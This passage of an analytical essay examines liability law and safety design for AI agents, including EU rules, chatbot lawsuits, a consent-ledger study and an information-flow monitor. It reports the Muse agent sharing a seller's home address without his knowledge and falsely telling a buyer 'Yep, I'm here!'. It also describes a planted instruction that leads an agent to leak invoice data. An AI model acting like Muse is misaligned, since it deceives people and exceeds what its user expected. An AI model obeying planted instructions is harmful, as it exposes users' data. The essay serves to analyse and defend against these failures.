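Makers can rely on users' expertise most directly through the sophisticated-user rule, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Johnson, an air-conditioning repairman, had completed a year-long course and held the highest federal certificate for working with refrigerants. The heat from welding pipes that still contain a common refrigerant can turn it into phosgene, a toxic gas. Johnson said that this had damaged his lungs and that American Standard, which made one of the units he worked on, should have warned him.

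The court ruled against Johnson because people in his trade knew or should have known about the danger. He said he had sometimes read the refrigerant's safety sheet but hadn't understood that he should avoid heating it. That made no difference because the test is what people in the trade should know, regardless of what one member has forgotten or misread. A manufacturer can't find out which technicians failed to learn from their training. The court also thought that too many warnings would lead people to disregard all of them, a concern similar to approval fatigue.

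Suppose a company sells an agent to professional programmers, and the agent shows them a forceful delete command before running it. A programmer who approves the command can't easily complain that nobody told him what it does. Under the logic of *Johnson*, this is true even if he had never learned. The office worker isn't in a trade that is expected to know shell commands, so the maker can't use the rule as a defense against him.

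Products with a mixed audience, such as Codex, are harder cases, because a company that advertises a tool for everyone will struggle to describe its customers as a trade. It might ask each user to tick a box saying "I am a developer". The court said that people who present themselves as trained must answer for the knowledge they claim, but it was referring to people who had completed a year of study and a federal exam.

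The rule also excuses only a failure to warn. Johnson's complaint included a design claim, but that claim rested on the same missing warning as the rest of the complaint. *Johnson* therefore doesn't settle a programmer's claim that deleted files should have gone to a recoverable bin, which doesn't depend on a missing warning. The court also left open what happens when a maker could have foreseen that sophisticated users would misuse the product.

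The rule also fits the evidence poorly, because people who know that attackers can hijack agents may still not notice when it happens. In Li and colleagues' experiment, technical professionals noticed no more attacks than anyone else. Yet a court could reasonably find that their profession knows about prompt injection, and the rule would then let a maker rely on that expertise even though it does little to protect these professionals.

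In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) suggests a better principle, that users should be more accountable when they are better able to make an informed decision about using the system. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and follows it blindly should share the blame. When a system is complex and users can't grasp its risks, he would leave more responsibility with the developer, who can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He also worries that too much liability would keep useful but imperfect tools off the market. That worry is fair for agents in general, but it applies less to a recoverable bin, which would hardly keep a product from launching.

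### Design before instructions in the EU AI Act

European law puts the preference for design into a statute, but only for some AI. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the relevant text of the EU AI Act as amended up to July 2026. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 5 sets an order much like the hierarchy of controls:

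1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to control the risks that remain.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The same paragraph of Article 9 requires makers to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect a deployer to have. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The California rule reduces what a maker has to tell expert users, whereas Article 9 can increase what a maker has to build for users who lack expertise. For example, the maker of an agent meant for payroll clerks can't design it as though a database engineer will be watching.

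The order of measures mostly doesn't apply to ordinary office agents, though it would be a strong argument for containment if it did. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components of regulated products. An agent sold for screening job applicants would probably qualify, but one that tidies folders would not. Article 9 is also about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include a leaked medical file but probably not a lost folder of holiday photos.

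Article 9 also does not seem to be in force yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The resulting amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, are now part of the Act.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. This might seem to conflict with Article 9, which puts measures that depend on people last.

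The two articles are compatible, because Article 14 largely requires the maker to design something that a person can oversee. A prompt that shows a payroll clerk a raw shell command would arguably violate both. Another part of the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer can do that, but a home user has nobody else to appoint.

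### Europe's new rules on compensation

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will matter more to most people who use agents. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). It extends strict liability along the whole distribution chain, including to companies that substantially modify an AI system, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December that year. Because agents change so often, lawyers will probably argue about when a particular version reached the market.

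The directive counts destroyed or corrupted data as damage, unless the data are for professional use. If an agent sold in Europe under the new rules deleted a family's photos, as in Davidov's case, the family could claim compensation, but a professor who lost his lecture notes, as Baude did, could not. According to the preamble, there may be no loss to compensate if the owner can restore the data for free, for example from a backup.

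It also states that a maker should expect misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine, and that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to the Texas court's view. The phrase "lapse of concentration" also describes approval fatigue well.

The user still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. A court can presume these things if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. It can also reduce the compensation if the user was at fault, but the maker can't escape liability through its terms of service.

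### Chatbots as products in American courts

American courts are still working out whether an AI application is a product. Companies prefer to call it a service, because strict liability generally covers only products.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and died by suicide. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss her claims, arguing that the chatbot was a service and that its words were protected speech. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

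That ruling decided only that the case could continue. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

Many more suits have followed. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it and gave him instructions for suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five complaints the same week. K&L Gates observes that plaintiffs now target a system's safeguards, default settings and marketing more than particular things it wrote.

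In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and cited terms of use that he had allegedly broken. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company says that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Google has argued that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

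These defences are not equally good. A murder plan that a user keeps to himself is much harder to foresee than a teenager breaking an age rule, and both are harder than an office worker clicking "allow". Prohibitions in terms of use are also a kind of warning, so under comment l they shouldn't excuse a design that a reasonable change would have made safe.

### What is different about agents

These suits are about what a chatbot said to someone. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the Washington think tank AEI, suggests that the ultimate issue may be whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. If it does, most claims of this kind would probably fail.

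The maker of an agent that deletes a folder has a weaker claim to that protection, because the complaint is about an action. The division in *Garcia* also supports this, because what a permission prompt shows, whether a sandbox is on by default and whether deleted files go to a bin are all features of the app.

The type of harm may be a harder issue. The chatbot cases mostly involve deaths. The older Restatement provision that Texas applied to Martinez covers "physical harm" to a user or "his property". A court would have to decide whether erasing files qualifies. Financial losses raise a similar question. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, described by K&L Gates, an insurer is trying to recover what it spent dealing with meritless legal filings prepared with ChatGPT.

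It may also be unclear whom to sue, because the agent, the model and the connector often come from different companies. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that a component's maker can be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. Under this test, a supplier that only sells access to its model might escape liability, but one that helps design the agent's permission system would find that harder.

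Legislators have started to fill some of these gaps. California's AB 316 bars companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, though they can still dispute what caused the harm. In Congress, Senator Richard Durbin's AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to certain AI systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue agents. That proposal would cover users as well as makers. If it became law, its effect on nonexperts would depend heavily on whether it distinguished between someone who orders an attack and someone who approves a command he can't understand.

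### Arguing the deletion case

Suppose the agent shows the office worker its deletion command, he clicks "allow", and the agent permanently deletes files he needed. Suppose also that a court accepts that the agent is a product and that lost files count as damage.

His lawyer would start with the alternatives. The agent could have moved the files to a recoverable bin or worked on a copy. Both are familiar techniques, and Cowork's first version already had a folder setting that blocked deletion. Evidence that competitors had adopted the stronger bead helped Martinez, and evidence about rival agents could help here. The lawyer would then point out that mechanics could at least learn from Goodrich's label what would happen to them. This prompt showed a line of code to someone the company knew was unlikely to understand it, so it served more to get his approval than to warn him.

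The maker's lawyer would answer that the user chose to approve the command. He saw a prompt before the agent ran it, and he could have refused or asked what it meant. He also chose which folder to share, asked for it to be tidied, and kept no backup despite the advice in the product guide. The lawyer would add that safer designs have drawbacks too. Confidential documents can linger in a recoverable bin, and a working copy is awkward for a very large folder. Millions of sessions end without any loss, and on this view a company shouldn't have to redesign its product for the few users who approve things they haven't understood.

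The office worker has the stronger argument. The maker's best point is about confidential documents, but a button for emptying the bin would deal with most of it. The claim that he could have refused holds only if he had some basis for refusing. His missing backup is a fair reason to reduce his compensation, but a weak one for denying it altogether.

He would also do better to focus mainly on the missing recoverable bin, which would have saved his files whatever he clicked, than on the wording of the prompt. If he argues that a clearer prompt would have saved them, he has to show that he would have refused the deletion, and Yan's participants often approved overreach even when it was plainly described. A medical malpractice doctrine that Herbosch mentions could help, because it lets a court award damages in proportion to the chance the victim lost. If a clear prompt would have given him a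 60 percent chance of saving files worth $10,000, he would receive $6,000.

His case would be much weaker if the agent had sent an email. A sent message can't be recovered from a bin, and an agent that can't send email is useless for the job. If the prompt showed him the whole message, the maker could fairly say it had done what comment l requires when no safer design is reasonable. That would be harder to argue if the agent had sent the message to 5,000 people, because a limit on recipients is easy to add.

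The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. If the email exposed a client's medical records, the client never saw a prompt or agreed to anything. Since the early twentieth century, American law has let people sue the maker of a dangerous product even if they didn't buy it. Sharkey's example is a pedestrian hit by a defective car. The office worker's click might make him or his employer partly responsible to the client, but it can't waive the client's claim against the maker.

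## Which risks still depend on people

An agent can cause harm without escaping its containment, using only the access its job requires. An agent that writes to clients needs their records, the address book and permission to send email, and the same access lets it email a client's medical records to the wrong person. An agent can also buy the wrong ticket with a card meant for tickets, share a draft contract with the other side instead of a colleague, or damage a spreadsheet in the folder its user asked it to tidy.

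An agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong one. Narrowing its access makes such mistakes less damaging, but the only way to rule them out is to not let it send email at all. Whether an email is right depends on what the user wanted or who the recipient is, and the software may have no record of either.

### A buyer at the door

Meta launched a general-purpose agent called Muse in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), anyone can use it with "no technical experience required". It is heavily contained. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and can use passwords without seeing them. A separate agent called Sentinel controls its access to the internet. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse can't override Sentinel and that Meta designed the system assuming Muse might be under attack.

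Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse used Robb's account to tell him, falsely, "Yep, I'm here!"

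While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that nobody outside the company could tell whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later learned that Muse had disclosed his pickup address because of the "always allow" permissions he granted when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which included the address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

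Neither report suggests that the virtual machine failed or that anyone attacked Muse. Muse had to message buyers to do its job, and a buyer collecting a keyboard needs an address. Robb's assumption was reasonable, because Meta says Muse checks with people before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and a message that tells a stranger where someone lives is more sensitive than most emails.

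Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta executives worried about people approving requests reflexively, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. That is sensible, but much then depends on which tasks count as lower-risk. Buyers ask whether the keyboard is still available and where to collect it, and Robb's permission apparently covered answering both questions. Users can give Muse much narrower permission, down to a single transaction, but they have to foresee the problem to choose it.

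Muse also seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item, a mistake that no permission explains. Meta acknowledged the error without further comment.

### What a contained product still asks of its user

Someone who uses Cowork or Muse still has to make several decisions:

- which folders or accounts to connect
- which connectors to add, and whether each may only read or also send and change things
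- whether a permission covers one action or all later ones
- whether to approve a particular message, payment or shared document
- whether the finished work is right

Office workers can answer some of these questions from what they know about their own files and colleagues. Connectors are harder to judge. Anthropic reviews those in its own directory and advises users to treat any others as untrusted and test them on fake data first, but few people will set up a fake mailbox to do that. A connector that runs on someone else's server can also change after the user approves it, so a decision that was sound at the time may later become unsafe. Even a trustworthy connector can deliver a document that contains an attacker's instructions.

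Users also decide whether an agent sees other people's messages. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

Anthropic's table gives Cowork's reliance on the user as "N/A". In the same row, Anthropic writes that Claude Code's users "must interpret bash", the language of shell commands, so "N/A" may mean only that Cowork's users don't have to. That reading is fairer to the company. It is mostly true of the sealed design, and sparing users that work is a real achievement. If "N/A" means that users needn't judge anything, however, it is wrong for every item on the list.

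But in the text around the table, Anthropic writes that the user controls which folder is the workspace, and that a compromised agent can reach only that folder "until the user adds connectors". "Must choose folders and connectors" would have been a more accurate entry.

### Prompts worth answering

Some permission prompts will remain, so designers should make them worth reading. A prompt normally describes only the next step, which can look harmless because the damage began earlier.

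*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved that recipient, and the file's name looks normal.

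Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, puts four things on one screen:

1. The user's original instruction, word for word.
2. The exact file, recipient and tool, taken from a trusted record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own description.
3. A short statement of the combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.
4. Links to the recorded steps that support the statement.

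Hossain and colleagues compared the ledger with three other prompts. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each design to a different group of 20. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
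| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description, and the ledger cut them by another 8.3 points.

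The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for task type, length and similar factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger leads to 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Given their model and data, there is a fair chance that the ledger is no safer than the log. The interval for the difference in comprehension also includes zero. The ledger does seem to be faster, but the interval for the time saved runs from a tenth of a second to 11 seconds. Hossain and colleagues also did not preregister their analyses.

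The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with each design. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for these cases.

Better prompts also made people refuse more harmless requests, from 8 percent with the short description to 14 percent with the ledger. If an agent asked about all of its 10,000 actions and ten were harmful, people who answered as the ledger group did would stop seven or eight of the ten but also refuse about 1,400 harmless actions. Answering the prompts would take 92 hours at 33 seconds each. Based on Anthropic's autonomy study, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would show about 80 prompts, which would take about 44 minutes. Careful prompts are practical only if the product reserves them for actions with serious consequences.

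Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than someone at home. Even with the best design, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Clear wording therefore isn't enough on its own, as Yan's experiment also suggests.

A real product could be blunter than the ledger. Hossain and colleagues left out any verdict so that the ledger contained no fact missing from the log, which kept the comparison fair. A company doesn't need to run a fair comparison, so its product could display, "You asked for totals only. This file lists every invoice," and let the user open the file from the prompt. Robb's prompt might have read, "Give your home address to a buyer you have never met?" He could have answered that in a second or two without knowing how Muse works.

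People may trust a confident summary that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues want a further study to measure how often people notice deliberately false summaries. Until someone runs it, the link to the underlying file matters as much as the summary.

### Work for an administrator

In a company, an administrator can take over many of the user's decisions, along with some work that most users would never do:

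| Job | In a company | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing connectors | An administrator approves a list | The user chooses, perhaps from the maker's directory |
| Limiting folders | An administrator decides which folders staff may connect | The user picks each folder |
| Limiting network access | An administrator lists the permitted addresses | The maker's default usually applies |
| Reviewing logs | Security staff look for unusual activity | The user may have a record but little reason to read it |
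| Responding to an incident | Staff cut off access, find out what leaked and warn those affected | The user does this, with whatever help the maker offers |

Governments have begun to describe these duties. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong, assess how it would affect their operations and continuously monitor what their agents do. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* lists access management and red teaming among the recommendations.

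The agencies also advise organisations to consider other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value ones. Dropping a task is elimination in the hierarchy of controls, and product makers have little reason to suggest it. For organisations that do deploy agents, the guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

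Administrators are much less help with harm through permitted channels. Anthropic points out that once a malicious document has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A log of Robb's sale would presumably have looked just as ordinary. A reviewer would have to know that Robb didn't want strangers at his house to spot the problem, and an administrator responsible for several hundred people's agents can't know such things about each person. Log review works better for patterns, such as an agent suddenly contacting 5,000 people.

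*Controls for agentic systems*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), defines residual risk as the risk left after a team has applied its controls. It says that no one can credibly claim a list of technical controls will eliminate every threat. It attributes residual risk to weaknesses in the controls, combinations of capabilities, human factors such as social engineering and misconfiguration, and dangers specific to a field such as medicine or finance.

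GovTech counts people among the sources of residual risk, but it also suggests human oversight of high-stakes decisions as one remedy. These positions are compatible if the overseer isn't the person an attacker has deceived. A company can have a second employee approve large payments, but someone who lives alone can't arrange a similar check.

GovTech also expects the team that builds an agent to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to add technical or organisational measures if it isn't. A government organisation that accepts the risk of using an agent in its own office also bears much of the loss, but when a company sells an agent to the public, the company accepts the risk and its customers may bear the loss, such as losing their photos.

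### Nobody in charge at home

The joint guidance addresses organisations that design, develop or use agents, according to A&O Shearman. It therefore applies to Meta, but it wasn't written for individual users such as a man selling his keyboard. Unless someone else does an administrator's work for him, it won't get done.

The maker is the obvious candidate to manage these risks because it can vet connectors, set network limits and notice when the same failure hits many customers. Meta already does part of this work through Sentinel, and Muse shows its users a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. But the record only helps users who look at it, and Robb had handed over the bargaining so that he wouldn't have to follow it. Meta did contact him about what went wrong, but he reviews technology for a living and his posts had spread widely, so a user with few followers may wait longer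 for help.

A maker also has a reason to give its agent broad access, because agents work better the more they know about their users, and an agent that keeps running into limits looks worse than a rival's. That is an argument for letting a company that doesn't sell the agent set some of the limits.

The maker of the operating system could do some of this work. On 2 October Apple announced new Mac controls for agents, because users may have granted them access without "full knowledge and understanding". A columnist, Jason Aten, had recently reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages. Meta's spokesman replied that Muse could do this only if users turned on both an Apple security setting and a Messages connector. Aten said he hadn't granted those permissions, and Grantham-Philips leaves the dispute unresolved. A company's security staff might have settled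 it from their own logs, but home users mostly have to rely on what the agent's maker tells them. If the operating system kept its own list of what each agent had read, they could check the maker's claims against it.

Relatives often look after each other's computers, and a daughter could choose which connectors and folders her father's agent can use. Products could make this easier by letting a trusted person set limits from another device. But many people have no relative who can help, and some have relatives who shouldn't be able to read their email, so the maker's defaults still have to be safe for people who get no help.

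### Caps, delays and drafts

Designers can turn some of these decisions back into engineering problems by limiting what a permitted action can do.

A spending cap is the simplest example. Suppose a payment company refuses any purchase by an agent that exceeds $50 or would bring the month's total above $200. The agent can then waste at most $200 a month, whether the cause is a planted instruction or a careless click. In the earlier formula, the cap lowers D, the damage a harmful action does. It won't stop small overreach, such as the $12 insurance and $25 lounge pass in Yan's experiment.

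The limit has to be enforced outside the model. Robb's minimum price was only an instruction to Muse, and Muse seemingly offered to go below it. If Marketplace itself had refused any sale under that price, Muse couldn't have completed one. It could still have told a buyer that Robb might take less, because software can check a number in a price field much more reliably than it can catch a hint in a sentence.

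Muse can pay with a one-time card number, which protects against theft by hiding the real card details from the shop. Meta says its payment partner also offers a return guarantee on eligible items. The guarantee helps more with an unwanted purchase, because it lets the user undo a mistake he notices later.

Delays give people the same chance with messages. If the software holds each email for ten minutes, the user can cancel it, but only if he finds out in time. An hour's notice that Muse was about to give out his address might have spared Robb a late-night visitor, but he might have been asleep. If a message could put someone in danger, the software should therefore not send it unless the user approves, which turns the delay back into a permission prompt with a longer deadline. Delays also don't suit urgent messages, such as a reply to a buyer who is already outside.

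With drafts, the agent writes the message and the user sends it. The connector should enforce this by giving the agent no permission to send. Muse, for example, lets people allow it to read email without allowing it to send. The user then reads the actual message in a program he knows. If there are 60 drafts a day, he will stop reading them, so drafts work best for unusual messages.

Routine replies can use a fixed text. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* describes an automatic reply to buyers who ask whether an item is still available. Sellers can preview and edit the reply before turning it on. They decide once, without a buyer waiting, and the reply goes out only in answer to that question.

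Meta could also treat a home address the way it treats a password. Muse never sees the passwords it uses, because separate software stores them. The same software could store the address and add it to a message only after the seller confirmed the buyer and the time. Muse could then bargain freely, and "always allow" would no longer let it tell people where the seller lives. The seller would also have to keep the address out of his profile and earlier messages, where Muse could read it.

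The monitoring program behind the ledger also tracks information as the agent uses it. When the agent creates a file, the program records every source the agent drew on and treats the new file as containing all of them, even if the agent copied nothing from some. The user's restriction on raw invoices therefore also applies to a summary built from them. Before each important action, the program checks the result against the user's instructions and blocks anything that breaks them or that it can't trace.

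Hossain and colleagues tested the program on two small open models. It reduced the number of attack runs in which the models carried out forbidden actions from 52 to six and from 58 to seven, out of 120. Completions of harmless tasks fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106 out of 120. Both models are far weaker than those in current products, so the number of successful attacks is weak evidence about Muse or Cowork. But the program itself doesn't use a model, so its performance should depend less on which one it monitors.

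The program depends on the user's instructions. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with those instructions, it caught 37.5 percent of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2 percent, and its false alarms tripled. It also needs complete records. With part of the record missing, it caught 63.8 percent, and blocking whatever it couldn't trace reduced the share of harmless work completed to 76.7 percent. Someone whose agent works across a mailbox, a bank and a dozen shops will often have gaps in the record.

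All of these measures need something that a designer or user can specify in advance, such as an amount, an address or a kind of file. A sales assistant may know that a discount is confidential until Friday because a manager mentioned it in the corridor. Unless he thinks to tell the agent, no cap or record will reflect this, and if the agent mentions the discount in a draft, he will have to catch it when he reads it.
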